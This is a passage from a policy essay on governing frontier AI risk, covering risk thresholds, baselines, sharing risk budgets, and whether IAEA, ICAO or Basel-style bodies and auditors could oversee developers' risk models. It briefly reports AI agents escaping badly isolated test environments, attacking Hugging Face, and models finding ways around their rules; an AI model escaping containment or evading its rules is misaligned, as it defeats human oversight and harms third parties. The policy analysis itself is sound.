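None of these bodies has everything a standard-setter needs. In nuclear regulation, engineering societies wrote the standard for risk models and the NRC endorsed it with exceptions, which was a reasonable compromise. For AI, the Forum or a standards body could draft the technical detail, and a public agency could adopt it, change it or reject parts of it. This would be faster than waiting for ISO/IEC to agree on everything, and the agency would make the final decision rather than the developers.

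The agency would also have to supply some of the figures. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments have intelligence about attackers and weak points in society. A developer has no good way to find out how many terrorist groups want a biological weapon. If the agency gave every developer the same estimate, it could learn more about the models by comparing the developers' results.

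### Value judgements inside the method

Some choices that look technical also affect how much risk people end up accepting. One is the baseline against which a developer measures the risk its model adds. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, developers have compared their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model and competitors' models.

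Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world starts with 0.1 large losses a year and a rule lets each new model add up to 10% to the risk left by the previous one. After eight releases, the risk could be

$$0.1 \times 1.1^8 \approx 0.21 \text{ losses a year,}$$

which is above the threshold of 0.2, although every release complied with the rule. A fixed baseline of 0.1 would have revealed the increase.

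Counting competitors' models in the baseline is also risky. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company might then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Suppose 20 models all help criminals equally well. Each developer could truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would change almost nothing, so all 20 would report almost no added risk while criminals used the models to do a great deal of damage.

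The agency should therefore publish its choice of baseline and its reasons, and let elected politicians overrule the choice.

### From a tolerable risk to a set of safeguards

Campos and colleagues start with a risk tolerance, which they define as the total risk society will accept from AI systems, and turn it into two measurements a developer can monitor. A "key risk indicator" measures a source of danger, usually what the model can do. A "key control indicator" measures how well the safeguards work, for example how often users get past them.

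Campos and colleagues give a fictional example using Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles that Murray and colleagues also used. In the example, if a model solves 60% of the tasks, its developer must reach a specified level of security to keep the chance of $500 million in damage below 1% a year. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that such links between a test score and an amount of damage are difficult to establish with current methods.

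A developer can also start from its safeguards and work out the highest capability it can allow. In practice it may have little choice, because few safeguards exist for the most serious risks. Campos and colleagues want developers to pause development if they cannot make their safeguards strong enough. They also want developers to do most of this work before the main training run, when no release deadline is near.

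For harms that are hard to count, the tolerable level of risk can be set as a maximum probability for a described event. One of their examples is a limit of 10% a year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. This illustrates the format, but few governments would want to defend a limit that high.

### The case for thresholds, and how to choose one

Koessler and colleagues make three more arguments for risk thresholds. If a company measures cyber and biological risks in the same units, it is less likely to spend heavily on the smaller one and neglect the larger. A threshold also obliges the company to act on its risk estimate, and it leaves the company free to find cheaper or better safeguards.

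A threshold gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, as banks did. One remedy is to ask different assessors about different steps, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, so that no assessor estimates the total risk. This makes it harder for an assessor to aim for a convenient answer, but the company still chooses the steps and could leave out an awkward one.

Koessler and colleagues therefore want thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. A developer that exceeded a threshold might have to carry out further tests or notify the regulator, which could veto the release. That is a sensible use of a rough estimate, but without a fixed rule, a company with a product ready to sell would put heavy pressure on the regulator not to use its veto.

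Regulators elsewhere have chosen tolerable levels by looking at risks people already accept, by copying other industries or by weighing costs against benefits. Copying gives a government little guidance, because it could find a precedent for almost any figure within a wide range. In a survey cited by Koessler and colleagues, the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

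Weighing costs and benefits is more principled but harder. Maritime regulators borrowed aviation's ratio of benefit to risk and estimated the benefits from company revenue. Revenue would be a poor measure of AI's benefits, since it could miss most of the value of a scientific discovery.

British nuclear regulators use two risk thresholds. They treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. In between, operators must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. This suits uncertain estimates better than a single limit does, because a small change in an estimate rarely changes the decision. However, "grossly" has no exact definition, which leaves room for legal disputes.

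### The Oxford proposal for common risk tiers

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports on a meeting that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative convened with experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. A risk tier is a category of expected harm with responses set in advance. The paper sketches tiers running from "acceptable" through "risky" and "dangerous" to "unacceptable". In one illustration, a 1% chance of serious harm is acceptable and a 5% chance is not.

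They would use numbers where the evidence allows, as in cybersecurity, and descriptions of scenarios where numerical errors would be too large. Capability tests would be the last resort. Each tier would include a safety buffer, so that a borderline model goes into the more dangerous tier. The buffer would be wider where measurement is poor or the possible harm is severe. Developers would have a reason to improve their measurements, because better evidence could narrow the buffer.

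Caputo and colleagues describe two ways to attach safeguards to the tiers. A developer could choose any combination of safeguards that keeps it within a risk budget, or a regulator could prescribe safeguards for each tier regardless of cost. A risk budget rewards developers for inventing new safeguards but depends on their own risk estimates. Prescribed safeguards seem better while those estimates are weak, provided the regulator can update the list quickly.

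All three proposals give public authorities the strongest claim to decide how much risk is acceptable. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent groups, because Campos and two of his co-authors also worked on the Oxford paper, as did Schuett, one of Koessler's co-authors. But the argument doesn't depend on how many people make it. A company that keeps most of the profit and bears little of the harm is a poor judge of how much risk everyone else should accept.

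### Severity without probability

AI developers currently set their own thresholds. At the Seoul AI summit in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but they could define those thresholds by what a model can do. The EU Code and the three state laws also let developers define their own tiers or capability thresholds. By contrast, Behrens and Özcan found that government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk in the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries.

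California's law sets how bad an event must be to count as a catastrophe (more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage), but not how likely a catastrophe may be. One developer could accept a 1 in 100 chance of such an event each year and another only 1 in a million. Both could publish a framework, follow it and comply with the law, even though the first would be accepting 10,000 times as much risk.

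Readers of the frameworks might not notice the difference. Campos and colleagues argue that developers set their risk tolerance implicitly when they choose safeguards, and that most outsiders cannot work out what it is. Developers also attach different consequences to their thresholds. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites Meta as a company that treats some thresholds as points at which to stop, while Anthropic and OpenAI use theirs mainly to trigger stronger safeguards.

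### Sharing one limit among several developers

Suppose a legislature kept California's definition of a catastrophe and added the missing probability. (All the figures that follow are invented.) It decides that AI models together may create at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe each year. There are five developers with four models each, and they share the limit equally:

$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times \frac{1}{5 \times 4} = \frac{1}{200{,}000} \text{ a year for each model}$$

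Then a sixth developer arrives with four models of its own.

| Response | Limit for each model | Total yearly limit | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The newcomer gets the same share and nobody else gives anything up | 1 in 200,000 | About 1 in 8,300 | The public |
| All 24 models share the original limit | 1 in 240,000 | 1 in 10,000 | The existing developers |
| The newcomer must buy shares or wait for one to become free | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 10,000 | The newcomer |

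If the incumbents' shares of the limit shrink to make room for a newcomer, a model that the regulator approved last year could become illegal although nothing about it has changed. If the newcomer has to buy a share from the five incumbents, they own something like a licence to endanger the public and can refuse to sell it. The regulator could reserve part of the limit for newcomers from the start, but it would have to guess how many there will be.

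Equal shares would also give the same allowance to a small model for chemists and a chatbot with a billion users, even though people use them differently. Setting a share for each model would reward developers for releasing more models, so it would be better to give each developer a single allowance of 1 in 50,000 to divide as it likes. American regulators made a similar change for rocket launches, replacing separate limits on debris, toxic gas and blast, each about 30 in a million, with one limit of 100 in a million for all three.

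Someone has to divide the risk that society will tolerate among developers. The Campos framework defines tolerance for society as a whole and then gives a developer a budget, but does not explain how to derive the budget from the total. If the developers agreed the shares among themselves, they would be dividing up a market, which competition authorities would probably challenge. The legislature could instead set the total and the rule for sharing it, and leave a regulator to apply the rule. The regulator would need estimates from every developer, including those abroad, and no existing body receives them all.

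The arithmetic also assumes that the risks can be added. The sum is too high if the same criminals would cause the same catastrophe with any of several models. It could be too low if agents from different companies together cause harm that none of the individual estimates covers. No developer could show from experience that its model's risk is below 1 in 200,000, since by the 3/*p* rule that would take about 600,000 years without a catastrophe.

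For now, the example is more useful for testing existing promises than as a rule. If a developer says that its risk is acceptably low, a regulator can ask what the total risk would be if 20 or 24 models carried the same risk. An annual chance of 1 in 1,000 may sound small for one model, but across 20 such models it could add up to about 1 in 50 a year.

### Fixed requirements without probabilities

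A government could avoid much of this by requiring specific protections instead of a probability. The US Navy does so in SUBSAFE, a programme it created after the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people on board. Its only purpose is to make sure that a submarine's hull stays watertight and that the submarine can recover from flooding.

According to Touzet and colleagues, the Navy certifies work only when it has "objective quality evidence", meaning facts that someone can verify by observation, measurement or testing, however skilled the people who did the work. For a part of the hull, this might include records of the metal's origin and the results of a pressure test. The Navy does not accept probabilistic estimates for certification, because nobody can verify them. Engineers do use probabilities to study new hazards, such as fires in lithium-ion batteries, when they have no test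 records to rely on.

Touzet and colleagues want comparable proof for AI harms so severe that, in their view, the probability must be zero. SUBSAFE has a weaker stated aim, "maximum reasonable assurance", and it covers two well-understood dangers in a machine that people designed part by part.

Current AI models cannot supply even that level of evidence about their own behaviour. A model that behaves well on a million test questions may still fail on one that nobody tried, whereas a hull that withstands a given pressure in a test should withstand it at sea. Some models also find ways around their rules, so even a well-drafted rule may not constrain them. Testers cannot stage a real loss of control to see whether people would recover from it. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI designs whose safety developers can prove, and into methods for understanding how existing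 models work. Campos and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated a process that could provide strong safety guarantees for large language models.

Fixed requirements are more practical for the equipment and procedures around a model. An inspector can check whether a supposedly isolated test network has a route to the internet, who holds the passwords and whether staff can shut down every running copy. Such checks might have exposed the shared service that OpenAI's agents used to reach Hugging Face. Caputo and colleagues suggest that protection against model theft may be worth requiring regardless of cost.

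Someone would still have to decide how much protection is enough. If a regulator required developers to keep out criminal gangs but not foreign intelligence services, it would be accepting the risk of theft by a state without quantifying it.

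## Would an international body like the IAEA or ICAO suit AI?

Parts of both the IAEA and ICAO would suit AI. These bodies and the Basel Committee write common rules and check how countries apply them, and the IAEA also sends inspectors to measure nuclear material. None of them licenses reactors, certifies airliners or approves banks' risk models, which is the kind of work people often have in mind when they ask for an "IAEA for AI". National authorities do most of that work, though EU bodies certify Airbus airliners and approve the risk models of the largest euro-area banks.

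An international body for AI could therefore help countries agree on how developers should model risk, and it could check whether each country has a competent regulator. But it would be poorly placed to judge whether one company's estimate of 0.3 large losses a year is right.

### What the three bodies do

The IAEA has binding powers for one of its two main jobs but not for the other, which is safety. Its 1956 Statute allows it to write safety standards, but these bind only the agency itself and the projects it assists. For everyone else they are advice, although many countries build them into national law. Some of the standards are guides to probabilistic risk assessment. A government can also invite foreign experts to review its nuclear regulator, one of its plants or even a plant's risk model, but it can ignore their recommendations. Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety of 1994, countries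 report on the safety of their plants and question one another's reports every three years, but the convention sets no penalty for a bad report.

The binding job is the inspection of nuclear material, which nuclear law calls safeguards. The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges countries without nuclear weapons to accept them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships out 15 kg. It should then hold

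$$100 + 20 - 15 = 105 \text{ kg}$$

If a country should have 105 kg of plutonium and inspectors find 104.6 kg, the missing 0.4 kg could be a measurement error. If they find only 97 kg, the missing 8 kg is roughly what the IAEA assumes a country would need for a first bomb, and the agency would demand an explanation. Its board can report a country to the UN Security Council, as it did with Iran in 2006. But even if inspectors accounted for all the plutonium, they would not learn how likely an accident is.

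The IAEA's compulsory safeguards also leave out the countries that matter most for AI. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, including the United States and China, and all five accept inspections only voluntarily. An AI body would have to start with those two countries.

ICAO's founding treaty, the Chicago Convention of 1944, lets its council adopt standards for civil aviation. Under Article 38, a country that finds a standard impractical to follow must tell ICAO how its rules differ. Since 1999 ICAO has audited every member state, checking, for example, whether the country has proper aviation laws and enough qualified inspectors. It does not audit airlines or manufacturers. ICAO had no power to ground the Boeing 737 MAX. National and European regulators grounded it one after another, with the American FAA among the last.

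The pressure to comply comes from other countries, which can restrict access to their airports. After an ICAO audit in early 2015 found serious problems with how Thailand licensed its airlines, Japan and South Korea barred Thai carriers from adding flights. The FAA downgraded Thailand that December, which stopped its airlines from opening new routes to the United States. Thailand put its airlines through a new licensing process, and ICAO lifted its warning in 2017.

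The Basel Committee has no treaty or legal force, yet its members generally adopt its rules. They wrote the rules themselves, and foreign supervisors and investors may trust a country's banks less if it ignores them. The committee also grades how well its members' rules comply and publishes the results. In 2014 it judged the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant", which was embarrassing but carried no penalty. Members can also delay adopting what they agreed, as American agencies have with the 2017 agreement.

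| | Legal basis | Force of its rules | Whom it checks | Result of a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA, safety | Statute of 1956 | Mostly advisory | Regulators and plants, by invitation | Recommendations |
| IAEA, safeguards | Treaties and agreements with each state | Binding | States, through inspections of their nuclear sites | Possible report to the Security Council |
| ICAO | Chicago Convention of 1944 | Binding, but a state can file differences | States | Other states may restrict its airlines |
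| Basel Committee | A charter, with no treaty | No legal force | Its members' banking rules | A poor published grade |

### Four kinds of AI institution

Researchers have drawn up many designs for an AI body. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, counts 49 proposals and sorts them into seven models. Ho and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, set out four:

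- a Commission on Frontier AI, in which experts would establish what scientists know about the risks and benefits
- an Advanced AI Governance Organisation, which would set standards, help countries adopt them and perhaps monitor compliance
- a Frontier AI Collaborative, in which governments and companies would develop advanced AI together and widen access to it
- an AI Safety Project, which would give safety researchers large amounts of computing power and access to advanced models

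Only the governance organisation would have much authority over risk modelling, but the commission could supply some of the inputs. For example, it could publish an agreed estimate of how many criminal gangs attack companies each year, so that developers in different countries could start from the same baseline.

The commission resembles the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research without telling governments what to do. *International AI Institutions* cites several reasons why the IPCC would be hard to copy. The IPCC followed almost two decades of international scientific assessments, and scientists agree much less about some AI risks than they did about the climate. AI researchers also depend on data that companies can withhold. Ho and colleagues themselves expect difficulty studying risks that have yet to appear, and worry that governments could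 politicise the work.

### Certifying countries and restricting trade

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) contains the most detailed plan for a governance organisation. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries, much as ICAO audits them. The organisation would set minimum standards for regulating civilian AI and check whether each country's laws and regulators met them. National regulators would oversee the companies, but countries without the staff to do so could ask the organisation to monitor them instead.

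Certified countries would enforce the standards through trade. They would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. After a transition period, a country might have to write these restrictions into its own law to be certified. The restrictions would apply by default, and governments would have to act together to avoid them. Normally, governments have to organise before they can punish an offender, and each is tempted to leave it to the others.

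If a country let developers release AI models without any risk assessment, it would lose its certificate, and all its AI companies, including the careful ones, would lose foreign customers. Those companies would then have a reason to lobby for a proper regulator at home. The same pressure worked in Thailand, where the whole airline industry suffered for the licensing authority's failings.

The threat of an import ban is much weaker against a large economy. AI is becoming part of so many American products that a full ban would hurt importers badly, and few governments would impose one. Customs officers would also struggle to tell whether somebody had used an uncertified AI model to design a pump or write its software, whereas an aircraft has a visible registration. A narrower ban, covering only AI services from uncertified countries, would be easier to enforce.

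Trager and colleagues make the scheme conditional on enough agreement about minimum standards. Countries might soon agree that developers must assess catastrophic risk and report serious incidents, but they are far from agreeing on how to estimate that risk. An early certificate would therefore probably show that a country had a regulator and some rules, and reveal little about the quality of the risk models.

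### Borrowing the IAEA's tools

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examines 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate countries' nuclear programmes. She looks for an AI equivalent of each one and considers how hard it would be to build, who would have to cooperate and how long it would take. She does not argue for or against an IAEA for AI.

The IAEA compares three kinds of information about a country: what its government declares, what inspectors find, and what the agency learns from other sources. The agency is more likely to catch a false declaration if it can check it against satellite pictures, trade records and inspectors' measurements. It learned the value of outside information after the Gulf War of 1991, when inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites.

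Krawec discusses three of the tools in detail:

| IAEA tool | What it does | AI equivalent | Her rating of feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source Information System | Collects news, scientific papers and company announcements for analysts to check | A public database on AI models, incidents and chip shipments | High |
| Voluntary Reporting Scheme | Lets countries report more than they must, such as extra trade data | Developers publish incidents, audits and the results of attempts to misuse their models | Medium |
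| Physical Inventory Listing | Requires an itemised list of the nuclear material at a site | A confidential list of the chips and other hardware in a data centre | Low |

The database is rated highest because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission, and the hardware list lowest because it would require an international body with the power to demand it. So the most practical of the IAEA's tools could be used for AI without creating a similar body, while the tools that would justify creating one depend on governments first giving it authority.

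None of the three would verify a risk model directly. The database could help modestly by collecting incidents that a developer left out of its estimates. If a company assumed that agents almost never escape from test environments, a public record of five escapes at other companies would be a good reason to question that assumption.

### Objections to the nuclear comparison

Many commentators have dismissed an IAEA for AI as unworkable, and Krawec cites Horowitz (2024) on this point. She says critics usually object because of differences in the technology, the difficulty of enforcement and the role of states.

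Plutonium is scarce, gives off radiation and cannot be copied. A trained AI model is a file that someone could copy onto a few disks, and the original would still be in place when the inspector arrived. The usual reply is that inspectors could count chips. Suppose, in round numbers, that a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and that a developer gets 40% of that in practice. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the cut-off in the three American state laws, would then take 100 days on about

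$$\frac{10^{26}}{0.4 \times 10^{15} \times 86{,}400 \times 100} \approx 29{,}000 \text{ chips,}$$

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. A building that holds 29,000 of these chips uses a great deal of electricity and is hard to hide. Trager and colleagues suggest exploring a registry of who owns specialised chips.

This reply is good but incomplete. Counting chips can help verify a limit on new training runs, but it won't reveal a stolen copy of a finished model, which can run on far fewer chips. Developers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, so a limit set this year would allow more capable models next year. Computation also indicates risk even less reliably than a capability test does.

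Private ownership is a weaker objection. Companies develop most frontier AI, but IAEA inspectors visit privately owned nuclear plants in Japan, and most large banks and many airlines are private too. In each of these industries, a government has authority over the company and deals with the international body on its behalf.

Commercial secrecy is a harder problem, because inspectors who understood a developer's systems well enough to check its risk model could also learn how to build a competing system, or pass the knowledge to their own government. Trager and colleagues want national regulators to deal with the companies, partly because they fear that states may try to use a monitoring organisation to get a company's technology. Krawec suggests keeping hardware lists confidential, as the IAEA does with countries' declarations.

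The drawback of this arrangement is that the international body has to trust the national regulator. An ICAO-style audit of the FAA would probably never have examined the faulty software in the 737 MAX. Auditors could have checked whether the FAA had enough staff to oversee the Boeing employees who did certification work on its behalf. That check is cruder than a software review, but auditors can do it without learning any trade secrets.

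International bodies are also slow. ICAO typically takes about two years to turn a proposal into a standard, and a frontier developer may replace its leading model several times in that time. An international rule about which test scores count as dangerous would be out of date before it took effect. Rules about procedure last longer. Since 1996 the Basel Committee has used the same boundaries for how often a bank's losses may exceed its forecasts, although banks have changed their models many times. A rule that developers must compare their estimates with incidents and explain the differences could last as long.

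The last, political objection is that the United States and China do not agree on a common authority. The United States and the Soviet Union did both join the IAEA in 1957 and back the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, during the Cold War. But they were mostly agreeing to limit other countries, which is much easier than accepting inspectors themselves.

An international AI body would not need every country to join at the start. The Basel Committee began in 1974 with about a dozen rich countries, and Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group could start the AI regime and admit others later. Without the United States or China, the group would have no authority over the AI companies' home countries, but it could still set conditions for selling in its own markets, as the EU does when it applies the AI Act to American developers.

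### The September appeals and the American refusal

Support for some kind of international body grew quickly in the autumn of 2026. On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched the appeal published as the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The 22 signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission, and included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. They wanted three things:

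- Companies should adopt open safety procedures, with mandatory testing before release and evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents.
- UN members should explore an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the appeal the same day, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign the appeal. It adds that the appeal is not binding, creates no agency and does not specify the thresholds.

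The proposed institution would combine the jobs of several existing bodies. ICAO sets standards and the IAEA verifies compliance, but neither exists mainly to convene governments in an emergency. The signatories also chose capability thresholds, which a developer could apply without estimating how likely any harm is. Governments would still have to decide at the meeting what to do, and to do that they would want to know how great the danger was.

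Two days later the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The heads of the leading companies asked for more international rules than the American government would accept. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways for states to evaluate AI models and verify commitments.

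Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the meeting that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He preferred governments to build their own expertise and share best practices, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN*. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency-response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation.

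For now, the American position rules out a body with authority over American developers. It leaves room for one that publishes advice, since "sharing best practices" comes close to describing the IAEA's safety standards or the Basel Committee's work.

### Scientists, Paris and Bridgetown

Around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed an open letter on 13 October calling for an international body to oversee advanced AI. The body would set containment standards for AI models that are good at hacking and keep a registry of serious security incidents, according to Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). Developers would at first have to keep such models on machines not connected to outside networks. The signatories thought voluntary commitments were not enough. A few days earlier, the EU's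 technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, had said that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems.

This request is smaller and more practical than the September appeal. It followed several incidents in which AI models broke out of badly isolated tests. An inspector can check whether a machine is isolated. The registry would also help risk modellers, who have very few records of how often containment fails.

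On 9 November President Macron gathered about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers, mostly by video. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands signed the resulting declaration at the launch, according to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Britain, Japan and the United States were not among these first signatories, although the British and Japanese leaders and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the talks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral also signed.

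The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits policymakers, researchers and developers to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and methods. Among the commitments reported in 2026, this is probably the closest a group of governments came to promising a common approach to risk modelling. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reports that the work would draw on an existing international network for measuring and evaluating advanced AI. It would focus particularly on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The signatories would also consider a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation, and governments would clarify who is liable for large-scale harm that crosses borders.

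The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacked teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The complaint is fair, because a company that signs and does nothing faces no evident penalty. Macron has since suggested one, arguing in a message to a summit in Barbados on 23 November that agreeing to the declaration's principles should be a condition of access to markets. By then 18 heads of state and government had signed.

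The UN and Barbados organised that summit in Bridgetown, where Guterres asked member states to begin work on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists its proposed contents, including shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models. Guterres wanted countries to develop the framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He leaves office at the end of December, so the deadline will fall during his successor's term.

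Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* reports that the summit's organisers were looking for common principles and methods that countries could adapt to their own systems, rather than a treaty or binding rules. Many countries would need help with this, partly because rich countries have about 500 teams that can respond to incidents and low-income countries have six, according to the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill.

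Barbados has AI customers but no frontier developer to regulate. Its prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed that a small country should be able to cut off a foreign AI model in an emergency, and said this "has to be a condition of the sale". Her proposal relies on market access for leverage, as do Macron's proposal and ICAO's audits. The Barbadian market is too small to sway a large developer, but a group of small countries that set the same condition might have more influence.

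### The UN panel, China's plan and the American talks

Most of the UN's own AI work is about evidence and discussion. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed 40 experts to an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The panel reviews existing research and publishes an annual report, much as the commission proposed by Ho and colleagues would. It also issues shorter briefs, and published the first on 21 September. That week, the panel described how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

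The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July, gives governments a place to discuss AI. *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (Donmez, 2026) reports that it attracted more than 4,000 participants from 170 countries and will meet again in New York in 2027. Guterres says 111 of those countries had never taken part in a discussion about AI before. This broad participation gives the Dialogue a better claim than any small group to represent the people an accident might harm, but a meeting that large, held once a year, is poorly suited to deciding how modellers should combine experts' estimates.

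Even support for these bodies has become divisive. On 24 November a General Assembly committee approved a Russian resolution supporting the panel and the Dialogue by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026) reports that Brazil, India and China voted for it and that the full Assembly will consider it in December. Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026) adds that the text warns against a few companies and states monopolising AI, and excludes military uses. Western countries opposed the resolution, although many of them back the panel, so the sponsor may have mattered as much as the content. The Assembly has planned an informal plenary meeting for 15 December.

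In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, to be based in Shanghai. China presented it mainly as a way to share AI with developing countries and coordinate national rules, so it sounds more like a forum than an inspectorate. American companies would be unlikely to show their risk models to an organisation based in China, and Chinese companies would distrust one based in Washington.

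The two governments have made more progress directly with each other. After Trump met President Xi Jinping on 24 September, they agreed to hold further talks and to have a channel for reporting AI incidents. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the next exchange was due by November. The agreement, which the Center on International Cooperation describes as narrow, creates no common standard. But a warning that an AI agent has escaped and is attacking foreign computers is useful even between governments that disagree about much else, and both sides could later use the reports as data for their risk models.

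### A different model for each task

The Basel Committee is the best precedent for setting modelling standards. The members of a similar committee for AI would be the public bodies that supervise or test frontier developers, such as the EU AI Office and the national AI security institutes, and they could start without a treaty. They could agree on a few common scenarios, the baseline for measuring added risk and how developers should report uncertainty. Each government would still decide how much risk to accept. Because the standards would have no legal force, an American agency could take part without accepting the global governance that Trump and Kratsios reject, though the administration might refuse even this. The network named in the Paris Call looks like a natural starting point.

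A committee of this kind would mostly represent countries with advanced AI industries or well-funded institutes. The UN panel could review the committee's assumptions in public, and the Dialogue could give other governments a chance to object. For instance, if the common scenarios covered only attacks on large American and European companies, a country with six people to defend its hospitals should be able to object that they leave out attacks on hospitals before the standard is final.

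ICAO is the better precedent for auditing regulators. Its method would translate into fairly simple questions about an AI regulator, such as whether it can demand a developer's risk model, whether it employs anyone who could find a mistake in the model, and whether it has ever told a developer to change one. The United States would do badly under the state laws now in force, since state attorneys general cannot punish a poor assessment. Governments could begin with reviews by invitation, like those the IAEA runs for nuclear regulators, and tie the results to market access once the auditors had shown that they were competent and fair.

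IAEA safeguards would fit only a binding limit on something that inspectors can observe. A cap on the size of training runs would qualify, and so might the kind of pause called for in the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. Rival governments would suspect each other of cheating, so they would need to compare evidence from inspectors, chip records and outside intelligence. Inspectors could not measure compliance with a treaty that limited each AI model to 0.2 large losses a year, because that figure comes from a calculation that the developer can adjust. They could check the scientists' containment standard much more easily, by looking for a connection between the machine and the outside world.

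## Who should audit the risk models?

A developer should neither choose nor directly pay the auditor of its risk model. Most of the schemes that American lawmakers and AI companies proposed in 2026 would let the developer do both. Several would also have auditors check something narrower than the risk model, such as whether a company had followed its own policy.

### What an auditor would look at

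In the invented example of AI-assisted break-ins, suppose the developer adds safeguards and then reports 50 attempts a year, a 15% success rate and a 2% chance that an intrusion causes a $1 billion loss. The result is 0.15 such losses a year, which is below the threshold of 0.2. An auditor would have five jobs:

1. Look for missing scenarios. The auditor should list ways the AI model could cause harm before reading the developer's list, because a ready-made list narrows what people look for. If the developer considered only its customers, the auditor might add thieves who copy the model, or the developer's own agents escaping from a test.
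2. Trace each estimate to its source. The 50 attempts might come from police records and the 2% from one consultant's guess. The auditor would ask how the developer chose that consultant and whether it had collected other estimates and left them out.
3. Check whether the steps depend on one another, for instance whether the same trick would fool two filters that the developer counts as separate safeguards.
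4. Run the risk model again with independent estimates. If the auditor's experts put the success rate at 25%, the result rises to 0.25 losses a year, which is over the threshold.
5. Compare the results with what the company did. The auditor would need dated copies of every version of the risk model, to see whether a high estimate ever delayed a release and whether estimates tended to fall shortly before one.

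An auditor who does all this can judge whether the developer has read the evidence fairly and how much other reasonable estimates would change the result. Nuclear peer reviewers already do much of this work, as did the bank staff who validated models under the old American guidance. The auditor still cannot certify that 0.15 is correct, because nobody can check an estimate of such a rare event against outcomes.

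### Model tests and compliance audits

In the example, outside testers could help with the 15%, but they would have no reason to examine the 50 attempts or the 2%. Signatories to the EU Code of Practice promise, with some exceptions, to let independent outsiders test their models. Even testing, a narrower job than auditing the whole risk model, is hard. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is "notoriously difficult" to build tests that reliably measure what the assessor intends, and that there is little agreement on the main risks.

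A compliance auditor checks whether a company followed its own policy. Such an audit has the same weakness as the state laws, because a company can follow its policy fully and still overlook the most likely form of attack.

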